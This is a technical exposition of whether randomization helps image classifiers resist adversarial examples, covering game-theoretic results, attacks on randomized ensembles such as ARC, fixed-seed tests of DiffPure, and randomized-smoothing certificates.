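*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) treats the two-label problem as a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender chooses a classifier h. The attacker chooses a rule that moves each input by at most ε, and its score is the share of inputs that h then mislabels. In a pure equilibrium, neither side randomizes, and neither could do better by changing its choice after seeing the other's.

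In this plain version of the game, an equilibrium can exist. Suppose the inputs for the two labels form symmetric bell curves on a line, and the attacker shifts every input toward the other label by the full budget. The curves move closer together but stay symmetric, so the best boundary does not change. Pinot and colleagues regard this equilibrium as an artifact of not penalizing the attacker for pointless moves, such as shifting inputs that are already misclassified. They compare this attacker to someone altering every image that a self-driving car's camera might receive on any trip.

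They therefore charge the attacker a penalty. The attacker's score becomes

error rate − λ · Ω,

where λ is between 0 and 1, and Ω is either the share of inputs moved or the average distance moved. With either charge, they prove, no pure equilibrium exists. The reasoning is easiest to follow with the charge per input moved. The attacker now moves only inputs that h labels correctly and that lie within ε of the boundary, because no other move pays. Once these inputs have crossed over, the strip they left contains only inputs with the other label. (The proof assumes that both labels occur, however rarely, everywhere.) The defender's best reply is to switch the label on that strip. The boundary is now elsewhere and the old attack is no longer the best one, so the two sides never settle.

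The second theorem shows how to benefit from this. Let h1 be any deterministic classifier, and let h2 be the best reply to the best attack on h1. If w is larger than both λ and 1 − λ, a mixture that uses h1 with probability w and h2 with probability 1 − w has a strictly lower penalized risk than h1 alone.

The table covers the case where the attacker incurs a penalty for each input it moves. It assumes that h1 already gives the better label far from the boundary, so h2 differs from h1 only within ε of the boundary. Each entry is the attacker's maximum score on one input.

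| Input | Against h1 alone | Against the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under h1, within ε of the boundary | 1 − λ | the larger of w − λ and 1 − w |
| Wrong under h1, within ε of the boundary | 1 | w |
| Correct under h1, farther away | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong under h1, farther away | 1 | 1 |

With λ = 0.3 and w = 0.8, the attacker's score falls from 0.7 to 0.5 on the first kind of input and from 1 to 0.8 on the second. The third row shows why the condition on w is needed. The attacker could move an input from far inside the safe region into the strip, where h2 would mislabel it, and gain 1 − w. The penalty for moving is λ, so the move raises the attacker's score only if 1 − w is larger than λ, which the condition rules out.

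The table also shows how much the theorem depends on the penalty. The mixture saves at most 1 − w on any input near the boundary, and 1 − w must be smaller than λ. The guaranteed improvement is therefore less than λ times the share of inputs near the boundary, and it goes to zero as λ does. An attacker with λ = 0.2 would leave an image alone rather than change it for a 15-point increase in the chance of error. Someone who fears detection or pays for each attempt may behave this way, but the fresh-draw risk has no penalty and takes the worst case over B(x).

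This dependence explains why two theoretical results appear to conflict. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues report that Pydi and Jog studied the two-label game without a penalty and found an approximate pure equilibrium, so deterministic classifiers can come arbitrarily close to optimal. Both this result and that of Pinot and colleagues are correct, since they concern different attackers.

Pinot and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists when both sides may randomize. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* showed a year later that it does. In the earlier example with three classifiers, each fooled by a different input, the defender picks each classifier a third of the time and the attacker submits a, b or c a third of the time. If the defender can use only these three classifiers, neither side can do better, and the attacker wins one time in three. At such an equilibrium,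 neither side loses by announcing its odds, so the defender can publish the probabilities and keep only the pick secret, as the fresh-draw risk assumes.

### The 2020 experiment and the attack that undid it

Pinot and colleagues turned the second theorem into a training method, Boosted Adversarial Training. They trained h1 by ordinary adversarial training, generated adversarial examples against it, and trained h2 normally on those examples. The system used h1 with probability 0.8 and h2 with probability 0.2. They attacked it with 100 steps of PGD on the average over both networks, which they could compute exactly, without sampling, because there were only two.

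On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 0.031 per pixel value, the mixture had 0.55 accuracy under attack, compared with 0.42 for a single adversarially trained network. Its accuracy on clean images was slightly lower, at 0.80 against 0.83. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, accuracy under attack was 0.40 for the mixture and 0.26 for the single network. The team warned that the method came with no proof of accuracy under attack and that better attacks always turn up.

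The figure of 0.55 was already doubtful on the paper's own numbers. Suppose that h1 was as vulnerable as the single network, which came from the same training method. An attacker could ignore h2 and aim only at h1. Even if h2 then labeled every image correctly, accuracy would be at most

0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.536.

The averaged attack did worse than an attack on one of the two networks.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, explain why. Consider an ensemble of linear classifiers, each with a weight vector v_i that the system picks with probability p_i. The gradient of the average loss is

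g = −y · Σ p_i · s_i · v_i,

where y is −1 or +1 and s_i is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well classifier i is doing. This is the gradient that PGD would follow against a single classifier with weights Σ p_i · s_i · v_i. No such classifier need exist in the ensemble, so the attack may be aiming at something that the system never uses.

Suppose x is at the origin of a plane and the attacker may move it a distance of 1. Classifier f1 fails once the horizontal coordinate passes 0.9, f2 fails once the vertical coordinate passes 0.9, and the system picks either with equal probability. Moving x straight right fools f1, and moving it straight up fools f2. Either move gives an error probability of 1/2. The averaged gradient points along the diagonal, where a step of length 1 reaches only 0.71 on each axis and fools neither classifier. An evaluator following this gradient would record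 a fresh-draw risk of 0, although the true value is 1/2. If the weight vectors point in opposite directions, they can cancel, and the attack does not move x at all.

The factor s_i adds to the problem because, with the usual loss, it is largest for classifiers that are already wrong, so the attack keeps increasing the loss of a network it has already fooled. In the 2020 mixtures, h2 had no adversarial training of its own, and its loss was probably easy to increase. The attack could raise the average loss through h2 while most predictions came from h1.

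ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers) takes the networks one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each one, it does the following:

1. Find the direction that reaches the network's decision boundary in the shortest distance.
2. Add enough of that direction to the current perturbation to fool this network, and rescale the total to fit the budget.
3. Keep the change only if the ensemble's average accuracy does not rise.

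For neural networks, ARC treats each network as linear around the current input, takes a small step, and repeats. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for two-label linear classifiers that all label x correctly, ARC finds an input that lowers average accuracy whenever one exists. The averaged attack has no such guarantee. ARC may still miss the worst input, so the accuracy it measures is also only an upper bound.

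They retrained the 2020 method's mixtures on several network designs and attacked them in both ways. Accuracies are in percent, and the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Data and network | Single network, PGD | Mixture, averaged PGD | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.73 | 61.61 | 47.43 |
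| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88 | 63.86 | 48.65 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

Under ARC, the mixture was worse than the single network in every listed setting, including those with a Euclidean budget. Random restarts did not strengthen the averaged attack. The ResNet-20 mixture's accuracy was 62.95% with ten restarts, slightly higher than the 61.10% from a single run. The restart with the highest average loss is not necessarily the one with the highest error probability.

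The grid search had put about 0.9 of the probability on h1. An attack on h1 alone would have reduced the ensemble's accuracy to at most 0.9 × 45.66 + 10, or about 51%, so no new algorithm was needed to rule out the 61.10%. Anyone who evaluates a randomized ensemble can run this check first, by attacking each member separately and repeating the calculation with its probability.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks that another team had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network kept about 87% accuracy on adversarial examples made for the other two but collapsed on examples made for itself. With equal probabilities, ARC reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 14.88%, although the similarity to the example with a, b and c might suggest a fresh-draw risk not far above a third. An image on which at least one network survives contributes at least a third to that average, so a single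 input must have fooled all three networks on at least 55% of the images. The defender's argument requires that no input fool all three, but the 87% figures show only that inputs made for one network seldom fool another.

### A bound that no attack can overturn

A better attack could overturn any claim that depends on a failed one. A year before the game paper, Pinot and other co-authors instead added noise inside the network and proved a bound on how far the output can shift. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* defines a classifier as robust with parameters ε, δ and γ if, for all but a fraction γ of inputs, no change within the budget ε shifts the classifier's label distribution by more than δ.

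The paper considers two ways to measure the shift. Total variation suits a classifier well and is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Rényi divergence is easier to compute for common kinds of noise, and bounding it also bounds total variation.

The true label plays no part in this definition. A classifier that ignores the image and flips a coin is perfectly robust, since its output distribution never moves. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* links the definition to errors. If total variation shifts by at most δ, the probability of a wrong label rises by at most δ too, so

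average fresh-draw risk ≤ error rate without attack + δ.

When the system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image and the attacker has a Euclidean budget ε,

δ = 2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The network sees only the noisy image. Noisy copies of x and of x' come from two bell curves that overlap, and no later computation can separate them better than the overlap allows. The bound therefore covers every network and every attack within the budget, including attacks that nobody has devised.

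At ε = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, δ is 0.38. The paper reports accuracy of a little over 0.82 on clean CIFAR-10 images and guaranteed accuracy of 0.45 at a Euclidean budget of 0.5. The guarantee weakens quickly at larger budgets. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean size of about 1.74. With the same noise, this raises δ to 0.92 and makes the guarantee nearly useless. More noise lowers δ but also makes the images harder to classify.

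### When mixing beats the best member

The matching penny gap, introduced earlier as the difference between known-draw and fresh-draw risk, determines whether an ensemble is worth randomizing. Averaged over the data, it gives

risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average gap.

Mixing therefore beats the best available classifier if and only if the average gap is larger than the amount by which the average member falls short of the best one, as Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show. A weak member lowers performance whenever it is drawn, and the gap has to make up for that loss.

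In one example with linear classifiers, there are four data points. One has label 1 and probability 1/2, and the other three have label 0 and probability 1/6 each. No linear classifier has an adversarial risk below 1/3, and two different ones, f1 and f2, achieve 1/3. Since their risks are equal, any gap puts the mixture's risk below that of the best single linear classifier. Picking each half the time gives a risk of 1/4, so the average gap is 1/12.

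The same calculation applies to the ResNet-20 mixture. PGD fooled h1 on 54.3% of images. If h2 can always be fooled, the average member's risk is 0.9 × 54.3 + 10, or 58.9%, which is 4.6 points worse than h1 alone. The mixture beats h1 only if the gap exceeds 4.6 points. With ARC, the mixture's risk was 59.3%, so the gap was close to zero. The risk can come out slightly above the average because the weight of 0.9 is approximate and PGD may have missed some failures of h1. Although the networks were different, wherever h1 could be fooled, some single input fooled both, so the attacker did no worse by having to choose an input before the classifier was drawn.

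Dbouk and Shanbhag followed their attack with a theoretical paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, which contains upper and lower bounds on the risk of randomized ensembles. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that its theorem on pairs of classifiers follows from their own formula. For a pair with risks R1 and R2, the formula is

risk = w · R1 + (1 − w) · R2 − min(w, 1 − w) · q,

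where q is the share of inputs at which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same x'. On each side of w = 1/2 this is a straight line, so its lowest point is at w = 0, 1/2 or 1. A pair should be mixed evenly or not at all. Weights such as 0.8 or 0.9 can at best tie, and a grid search that prefers them is a sign that the attack used in the search is too weak.

The risk of an ensemble of M equally likely networks is at least 1/M of the risk of its most vulnerable member. If an attacker can fool a particular member with some input, that input succeeds at least as often as the system picks that member, which is 1/M of the time.

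### A deterministic rival for every two-label classifier

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compare the randomized classifier with deterministic classifiers built from it, as well as with the members of the ensemble. They prove that, for every randomized classifier with two labels, there is a deterministic classifier whose average risk under attack is no higher than the randomized classifier's fresh-draw risk.

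The argument is short. Let p(x') be the probability that the randomized classifier gives x' the label 1. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, define a deterministic rule:

h_t(x') = 1 if p(x') > t, and 0 otherwise.

Now draw t uniformly at random and ask how often an attacker who sees t can fool h_t at an input x. If the true label is 1, the attacker needs an x' in B(x) with p(x') ≤ t. Such an input exists when t is at least as large as the smallest p in B(x), which happens with probability

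1 − min p(x') = max (1 − p(x')).

This is the fresh-draw risk at x. If the true label is 0, the attacker needs p(x') > t, and the probability is max p(x'), which is again the fresh-draw risk. Averaging over the data gives

average fresh-draw risk = average over t of the risk of h_t.

The rules h_t have nested boundaries, so their matching penny gap is zero and seeing t does not help the attacker. The randomized classifier's adversarial risk is therefore the average of the risks of the individual thresholds, so at least one threshold does as well or better.

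In the three-classifier example, let the true label of x be 1. The probability p is 2/3 at a, b and c, and 1 elsewhere in B(x). Every threshold below 2/3 gives the right label throughout B(x), and every threshold from 2/3 up fails at a, b and c. The average risk over thresholds is 1/3, equal to the fresh-draw risk, and the majority vote (t = 1/2) has a risk of 0.

The example with a single input is too easy, because a rule that always answers 1 would do as well. Add an input z with true label 0 that is twice as common as x, and suppose that two of the three classifiers assign label 1 to some d in B(z). The fresh-draw risk is 1/3 at x and 2/3 at z, which averages to 5/9. The majority vote is right around x but wrong at d, so its risk is 2/3, worse than picking a classifier at random. A rule that answers 1 only when all three classifiers agree on 1 is right around z but wrong at a, so its risk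 is 1/3. The theorem guarantees that a good threshold exists, but it need not be one half, and finding it takes data and a reliable attack.

With two labels, some deterministic classifier can match any fresh-draw risk that a randomized classifier achieves. For a randomized ensemble, the deterministic classifier is a weighted vote. For a classifier that adds noise to the input, it is a slight generalization of a smoothed classifier. This undercuts the claim that an unpredictable classifier is inherently harder to fool.

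### Limited models, compute and many labels

The deterministic rival may lie outside the set of classifiers that the defender can or will use. In the example with four points, the mixture of f1 and f2 has a risk of 1/4, and the thresholds produce two rules: answer 1 if either classifier does, or answer 1 only if both do. One of these rules must have a risk of at most 1/4. With points of probability 1/2 and 1/6, the only possible risks that low are 0 and 1/6, so that rule has a lower risk than the mixture. But its boundary has a corner where two lines meet, so no linear classifier can reproduce it. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that if the defender's set already contains every such "either" and "both" combination of its members, randomized ensembles drawn from it offer no advantage.

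The more practical objection to a vote is that it takes more compute. A vote among ten networks runs all ten for each prediction, while a system that picks one at random runs only one. Dbouk and Shanbhag, whose attack broke the existing randomized ensembles, still find the lower compute attractive and want better training methods for these ensembles. A defender with limited compute should compare the random pick with the best single network that runs on the same compute, and the single network did better in the ARC results. The theory doesn't rule out a better-trained ensemble reversing that result.

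The theorem also covers only two labels. With three, a randomized classifier can beat every deterministic one, however flexible. Suppose three equally common inputs x1, x2 and x3 have labels 1, 2 and 3, and each pair of perturbation sets overlaps but no input lies in all three. A deterministic classifier gives each point in an overlap a single label, so at least one of the two inputs sharing that point is vulnerable. The classifier can protect x1 by assigning label 1 throughout both of its overlaps, but x2 and x3 then fail. Because every two inputs share an overlap, a deterministic classifier can protect at most one of the three, and its lowest possible risk is 2/3.

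If the classifier flips a coin in each overlap to choose between the two labels that meet there, every input has an error probability of at most 1/2, and the risk is 1/2. A ring of three inputs in which neighbours always have different labels needs at least three labels, because with only two labels, two of the inputs would share a label and not conflict.

Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, use graph theory to study such conflicts. They identify three conditions on where the data lie that are necessary for randomization to help, and construct several distributions for which it significantly lowers the best achievable risk. They assume discrete data, and it is unsettled whether photographs in ten or a thousand classes meet the conditions. In the example, the perturbation sets of differently labeled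 inputs have to overlap. At a budget of 8/255, this would require two photographs of different things whose corresponding pixel values differ by at most 16/255. Such pairs are probably rare in clean image collections, though fine-grained or badly labeled collections may contain more of them.

### Noise against attackers who can only query

The discussion above assumes that the attacker has full access to the model. A separate argument for randomness concerns attackers who can only submit inputs and read the answers, as with a commercial service. Noise can make adversarial examples harder for these attackers to find, even if it leaves the fresh-draw risk unchanged.

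An attacker who sees the classifier's scores can estimate a slope by submitting two nearby inputs:

slope ≈ ( L(x' + s·u) − L(x' − s·u) ) / 2s,

where u is a direction and s a small distance. If each answer carries independent noise with standard deviation τ, the estimate has noise with standard deviation τ / (√2 · s). Dividing by a small s makes the noise much larger. With s = 0.01 and τ = 0.02, the noise in the slope is 1.41. To measure a slope of 0.5 with noise of half that size, the attacker must average 32 pairs, or 64 queries where a deterministic classifier needs two. Noise too weak to change most labels can still have this effect.

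Attackers who see only the label face a similar problem. They typically look for the decision boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between a correctly labeled image and a mislabeled one. Ten halvings take ten queries when the answers are reliable. If each answer is right only 80% of the time, the whole search succeeds with probability 0.8^10, about 11%. Taking the majority of 15 answers at each step raises that to about 96%, but requires 150 queries. Near the boundary, the answers are close to a coin flip, so the attacker needs even more queries.

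A claim that randomness protects a classifier has to include a number of queries and say whether the service returns scores or labels, because randomness only increases the number of queries an attack needs, and an attacker can always make more. Attackers can also avoid the extra queries by building the adversarial example on their own network and submitting it once. DiffPure's accuracy on SVHN is much lower under gradient attacks than under black-box attacks, which suggests how much of this protection may disappear if the weights leak. A fixed seed would also remove the protection, because repeating a query would return the same answer and the attacker could see the effect of small input changes without noise.

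## The case for removing randomness

Lucas and colleagues advise designers of white-box defenses to avoid randomness wherever possible, both in the running system and in its evaluation. They say designers who do use randomness should also evaluate a deterministic version. They accept that randomness hinders attackers who can only submit queries.

The attraction is how little a deterministic claim has to specify. It need not say whether the attacker moves before or after the draw, or how many attempts the attacker gets. If the classifier always uses the same random values d, the claim becomes

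f(x'; d) = y for every x' in B(x).

Once the randomness is removed, a robustness claim needs only the quantifier "for every", and anyone with the seed can reproduce a failure. Testing is also easier, because noise can no longer make a weak defense look strong and the evaluator does not have to design an attack for a particular kind of randomness.

The case for removing randomness depends on the defense still working once the seed is fixed. Lucas and colleagues argue that a sound defense will. If its robustness comes from a mechanism such as voting or denoising, that mechanism should still work when the random numbers never change.

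### Three defenses with a fixed seed

They tested this by converting three published defenses to reset the seed before every prediction, so that each system always adds the same noise. They then ran PGD on CIFAR-10 images against both versions of each defense, using its published code. The seed also resets during the attacker's runs, so the attack on the fixed version optimizes against exactly the noise that the system will use.

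Randomized smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of an image. Its fixed and random versions reached the same accuracy under attack at about five copies, far fewer than the 100 in the original defense. Lucas and colleagues credit the vote itself for the robustness. An attacker who knew the five noise patterns did no better than one who didn't, so inputs that fooled the classifier under those patterns must mostly have fooled it under others too.

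The second defense uses an energy-based model, a network that classifies an image and also scores how typical it is of the training data. The defense adds noise to the image, then changes it step by step to make it more typical. It can do this to one, two or five copies in parallel. At four perturbation sizes, the fixed and random versions gave nearly identical results. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attack that works badly against both would also produce matching results.

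Lucas and colleagues made an exception for DiffPure. Besides the single fixed seed, they tried cycles of up to 100 seeds, in which each prediction used the next seed.

| Noise used by DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One seed | 67% |
| Two seeds, alternating | 83% |
| Three seeds, in rotation | 88% |
| Fresh noise each time | 88% |

Since 67 is 76% of 88, they concluded that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising.

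### The attack behind the 88%

The 88% figure is too high to be a measure of robustness. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* and reported 89.02% accuracy on clean images with the smaller of their two classifiers. With that classifier, the attack by Lucas and colleagues would have lowered DiffPure's accuracy by about one percentage point. Nie and colleagues' own attack had already reduced accuracy to 70.64%, and even BPDA had lowered it to 81.40%.

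Lucas and colleagues say they used A-PGD, the AutoAttack version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They don't state the budget or how many draws the attack averaged, so it is unclear why the attack was weak. Later attacks lowered DiffPure's accuracy much further. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports 46.88% with the smaller classifier and 45.31% with the larger one, close to the 46% that Li and colleagues measured.

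The seed-cycle results also fail a simple check. Suppose the attacker ignores all but one seed in the cycle and optimizes against that one. Whenever it comes up, accuracy is 67%. On the other seeds, accuracy is at most about 89%, assuming that a perturbed image is no easier to classify than a clean one. With two seeds the average is at most

(67 + 89) / 2 = 78%,

and with three it is at most 82%. Lucas and colleagues measured 83% and 88%. Their attack on the cycling versions therefore did worse than an attack on a single seed would have done. At least part of the recovery from 67% to 88% came from the attack losing its way as the noise changed.

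### What the 21-point drop means

Fixing the seed gives PGD a steady gradient, which strengthens the attack, and also lets the attacker tailor the input to the one noise pattern the classifier will use. If the first effect explains the 21-point drop, a better attack would have caused the same drop in the random version. If the second explains it, the randomness was protecting the classifier because the attacker could not predict the noise. Separating the two effects requires an attack that is strong against both versions.

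Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, ran such a comparison on a purifier of the same general design. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its accuracy under PGD was 71.9% when the noise varied and 23.7% when the seed was fixed. Averaging over draws lowered the accuracy with varying noise to 59.3%. Clean accuracy was about 86% either way. On ImageNet at 4/255, fixing the seed lowered accuracy under BPDA from 63.7% to 29.5%. Liu and colleagues measured 16.8% for a similar CIFAR-10 purifier when the attacker knew all the noise.

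The fixed version therefore kept 40% of the accuracy that the varying version had under averaging, and a third of the accuracy that the varying version had under plain PGD. The 76% that Lucas and colleagues reported depended on a weak attack, and the conclusion that denoising provides most of the robustness does not hold for DiffPure.

Their experiment may also have left some randomness in place, because DiffPure's denoising stage adds noise too. If the reset covered only the noise added at the start, the "deterministic" version was still partly random, and 67% overstates how robust a fully deterministic version would be. The overstatement could be large, because an attacker who knew only the starting noise gained less than two points in Liu and colleagues' tests.

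Still, the denoising does contribute. Without a purifier, Liu and colleagues' classifier had 0% accuracy at this budget, so the remaining 16.8% came from a mechanism that works with fixed noise. Yuezhang and Wei's measurements indicate that this mechanism is contraction, in which the purifier maps similar images to nearly the same output. With fixed noise, a cluster of perturbed images with a radius of 1.00 shrinks to a radius of 0.24, so the attacker's change reaches the classifier at about a quarter of its size. The purifier doesn't remove the attacker's changes. The purified image is farther from the clean one than the attacked image was, at an average Euclidean distance of 3.64 instead of 1.08, but it usually keeps its label.

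This shrinkage can even be used to predict robustness without attacking the purifier. Yuezhang and Wei measured how much each purifier shrinks random perturbations, then looked up how often the classifier without a purifier withstands attacks of the reduced size.

| Purifier, with fixed noise | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in both stages | 26.0% | 23.7% |
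| Noise only while denoising | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| Noise only at the start | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The deterministic approach is useful here because fixing the noise exposed a mechanism that variation between draws had hidden. Designers can measure and improve this mechanism.

### Subspace Grid-sweep

Lucas and colleagues also propose a test that detects attacks misled by bad gradients. Subspace Grid-sweep searches a thin slice of B(x) thoroughly and checks whether PGD finds the failures there. For each test image, the evaluator does the following:

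1. Choose between one and six perpendicular directions in the space of images. Together they define the slice.
2. Lay an evenly spaced grid over the part of the slice that lies within the budget, and classify every point on it.
3. Classify the same number of randomly chosen points in the slice, to catch failures that fall between grid points.
4. Run PGD inside the slice, with one start and then with 10 and 20.
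5. Compare which images each method managed to get misclassified.

If the grid finds failures that PGD misses, the gradient is misleading, and PGD's results on the full image are suspect too. The grid has to become coarser as directions are added. One direction gets 1,001 points, but six directions get only nine points each, which is already up to 9^6 = 531,441 points per image.

The demonstration compared an undefended network with k-Winners-Take-All, a defense that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Other researchers had already shown that this defense obfuscates gradients. Attacks could change each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5. Each entry is the number of vulnerable images one method found, as a share of those found by at least one method.

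| Network | Grid | Random points | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 95% | 88% | 63% | 86% | 91% |

With enough starts, PGD found every vulnerable image in the undefended network. Against k-Winners-Take-All, it still missed some after 20 starts. The gap between PGD and the grid was widest in six directions, where the grid found all of the known failures and PGD found 83%. The defense made adversarial examples harder to find by gradient but did not remove them.

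One run determines a deterministic classifier's label at each grid point, so a wrong label proves a vulnerability, but a randomized classifier's label is only one sample. If every point in the six-direction grid had an error probability of one in a thousand, a single pass would return about 530 wrong labels, none of them marking a weak spot. Estimating an error probability near 10% to within about one percentage point takes about 900 runs per point, or 478 million for the grid. An evaluator could avoid most of these runs by rerunning only the suspicious points, but would then miss weak spots that happened to pass the first time. Each point must have a definite label for the grid to verify that failures exist and that PGD missed them.

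Even then, the test is better evidence about the attack than about the defense. Searching six directions out of 3,072 leaves almost all of B(x) unexplored, so a grid with no adversarial examples is not evidence of robustness. If the slice contains no adversarial examples, no method will find any there, and the comparison is uninformative. Lucas and colleagues do not report running the test on their three converted defenses. A sweep along a single direction would have taken only 1,001 purifications per image on one-seed DiffPure, and might have shown whether A-PGD was missing failures.

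### What a fixed seed gives away

If the generator is sound, an attacker who learns the random numbers behind one prediction learns nothing about the next when the draws are fresh, but a single leak exposes the noise behind every later prediction when the seed is fixed. Yuezhang and Wei's purifier has 59.3% accuracy in the first case and 23.7% in the second.

Keeping the seed secret helps for a while. In the experiments, perturbations optimized for one seed transferred badly to another, leaving accuracy at 77.4%, so an attacker who steals the weights still needs the seed. But that attacker can run the system offline under candidate seeds and discard those that produce different labels from the live service. Inputs near the decision boundary are the most useful for this because different seeds label them differently. If each answer ruled out half of the candidates, 32 answers would identify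 one seed among four billion. Simulating all four billion would take enormous compute, but a common choice such as 0 or 42 is easy to guess. Even without the seed, an attacker can search for a wrong label with ordinary queries, and because the seed is fixed, an input that is misclassified once will be misclassified every time, whoever submits it.

Lucas and colleagues concede that randomized smoothing also loses its certificate when the system reuses noise that the attacker knows, because the attacker can optimize against those noisy copies of the input. Their attack failed to exploit this, and they leave the mismatch between theory and experiment as a question for future work.

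### The reply from those who keep randomness

Liu and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the fixed-noise results. They reason that if a purifier is much weaker once the attacker knows the noise, hiding the noise must help the defense. To test whether one input could defeat many draws, they gave the attacker 128 complete sets of noise and let it follow the average gradient over all of them. The resulting perturbations raised the loss only moderately, while those made for a single known set raised it steeply. They conclude that no one direction is harmful for every draw. The experiment used a single gradient step on 128 images and measured loss instead of errors, so a longer search might still find inputs that are misclassified under most of the 128 sets of noise.

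Yuezhang and Wei reject this use of the evidence. They call the fixed-seed accuracy "bona fide" robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking. In their view, EOT is a transfer attack because it optimizes against an average of many purifiers but is scored on one that was not in that average. EOT's perturbations had a correlation of only 0.17 with those optimized for the noise used in scoring.

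But gradient masking normally means that the attacker missed a better input it could have found. When the system draws its noise after the attacker commits to an input, the attacker cannot tailor the input to that noise, so a low correlation with the tailored input does not show that EOT missed anything. A defender who keeps randomness can therefore accept all of Yuezhang and Wei's measurements and still report fresh-draw accuracy, provided it is measured with a strong attack. That condition is hard to meet. With 200 steps and 20 draws per step, Liu and colleagues reduced their purifier's accuracy from 47.27% to 41.02%, and stronger attacks may reduce it further.

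A defender who removes randomness makes a claim that does not depend on secrecy. For Yuezhang and Wei's purifier, it would read: "Run with this published seed, the system always gives the same image the same label. We attacked it with full knowledge of the weights and the seed, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. It kept the correct label on 23.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images we tried, and a better attack could lower that figure." Neither a leaked seed nor a persistent attacker can falsify this claim. Changing the seed creates a different classifier, though, which the defender would have to test before making the same claim.

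## The case for using randomness only in the proof

Fixing the seed makes a classifier deterministic, but anyone who learns the seed can attack that one noise pattern. Other researchers get determinism without choosing a pattern by defining the classifier by its most common answer over all possible noise. They use random samples only to estimate that answer, then publish a certificate, a proof that no input within a stated distance changes the label.

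### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Start with any classifier f, called the base classifier, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier g returns

g(x) = the label c for which Pr( f(x + noise) = c ) is largest.

This is the deterministic majority vote from the first section, with Gaussian noise as the draw.

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, took the idea of a certificate from noise out of privacy research. Differential privacy adds noise to a computation on a database so that changing one record barely alters the distribution of results. They treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. With enough noise, every label's average score obeys

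average score at x ≤ e^a · (average score at x') + b

for every x' within the budget, where a and b are small constants set by the noise. A label that leads by a wide enough margin at x must therefore still lead at x'. Their system, PixelDP, produced the first certificates for a network of ImageNet size. It guaranteed about 60% accuracy against Euclidean changes of up to 0.1, at a cost of roughly nine points of ordinary accuracy.

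The privacy bound was loose. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replaced it with the best possible one. Let q be the probability that f gives a noisy copy of x its top label, and let p be a lower bound on q that is above one half. Then g gives the same label to every input closer to x than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and distance is Euclidean.

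The proof looks for the f that would help the attacker most. Noisy copies of x form a cloud, and noisy copies of an x' at distance d form an overlapping cloud of the same shape. All that anyone knows about f is that it gives the top label to at least a share p of the first cloud. The worst f spends that share on points that are common in the first cloud and rare in the second. For Gaussian noise, the ratio between the two clouds depends only on how far a point lies along the line from x to x'. The worst f is therefore a flat cut across that line, with the top label on the near side. To hold a share p of the first cloud, the cut must lie σ · Φ⁻¹(p) beyond x. The share of the second cloud on the near side is then

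Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ ),

which stays above one half until x' reaches the cut, at d = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Any other f with the same p keeps at least as much of the second cloud.

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R = 0.64. At least 75% of the noisy copies still get the top label at a distance of 0.3, and at least 53% do at 0.6. The label keeps its majority at any distance below 0.64.

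The same numbers imply that a randomized classifier that adds noise once and returns f's output has a fresh-draw risk of at most 25% at a budget of 0.3. The total variation bound from *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* gives a looser limit of 34%, because it doesn't take into account f's confidence at x. The vote g has a risk of 0 at the same budget.

The formula holds for any f, so the base classifier can be any size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger ball can be certified from p alone. For a particular f, the certified radius may still be far smaller than the distance over which the label actually stays the same. They construct an f whose smoothed version gives the same label everywhere but whose certified radius at one input is arbitrarily close to zero, so a small radius is not evidence that an attack exists.

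### Estimating the vote from samples

Nobody can compute q exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it with a procedure called CERTIFY:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and note the most common label.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute from the count a lower bound p that exceeds the true q with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
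4. If p is above one half, return the label and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The copies in step 2 must be fresh because reusing the sample that picked the label would make the label look too strong. In the example above, f has to give the label to about 90.3% of the 100,000 copies for the bound to be 0.9.

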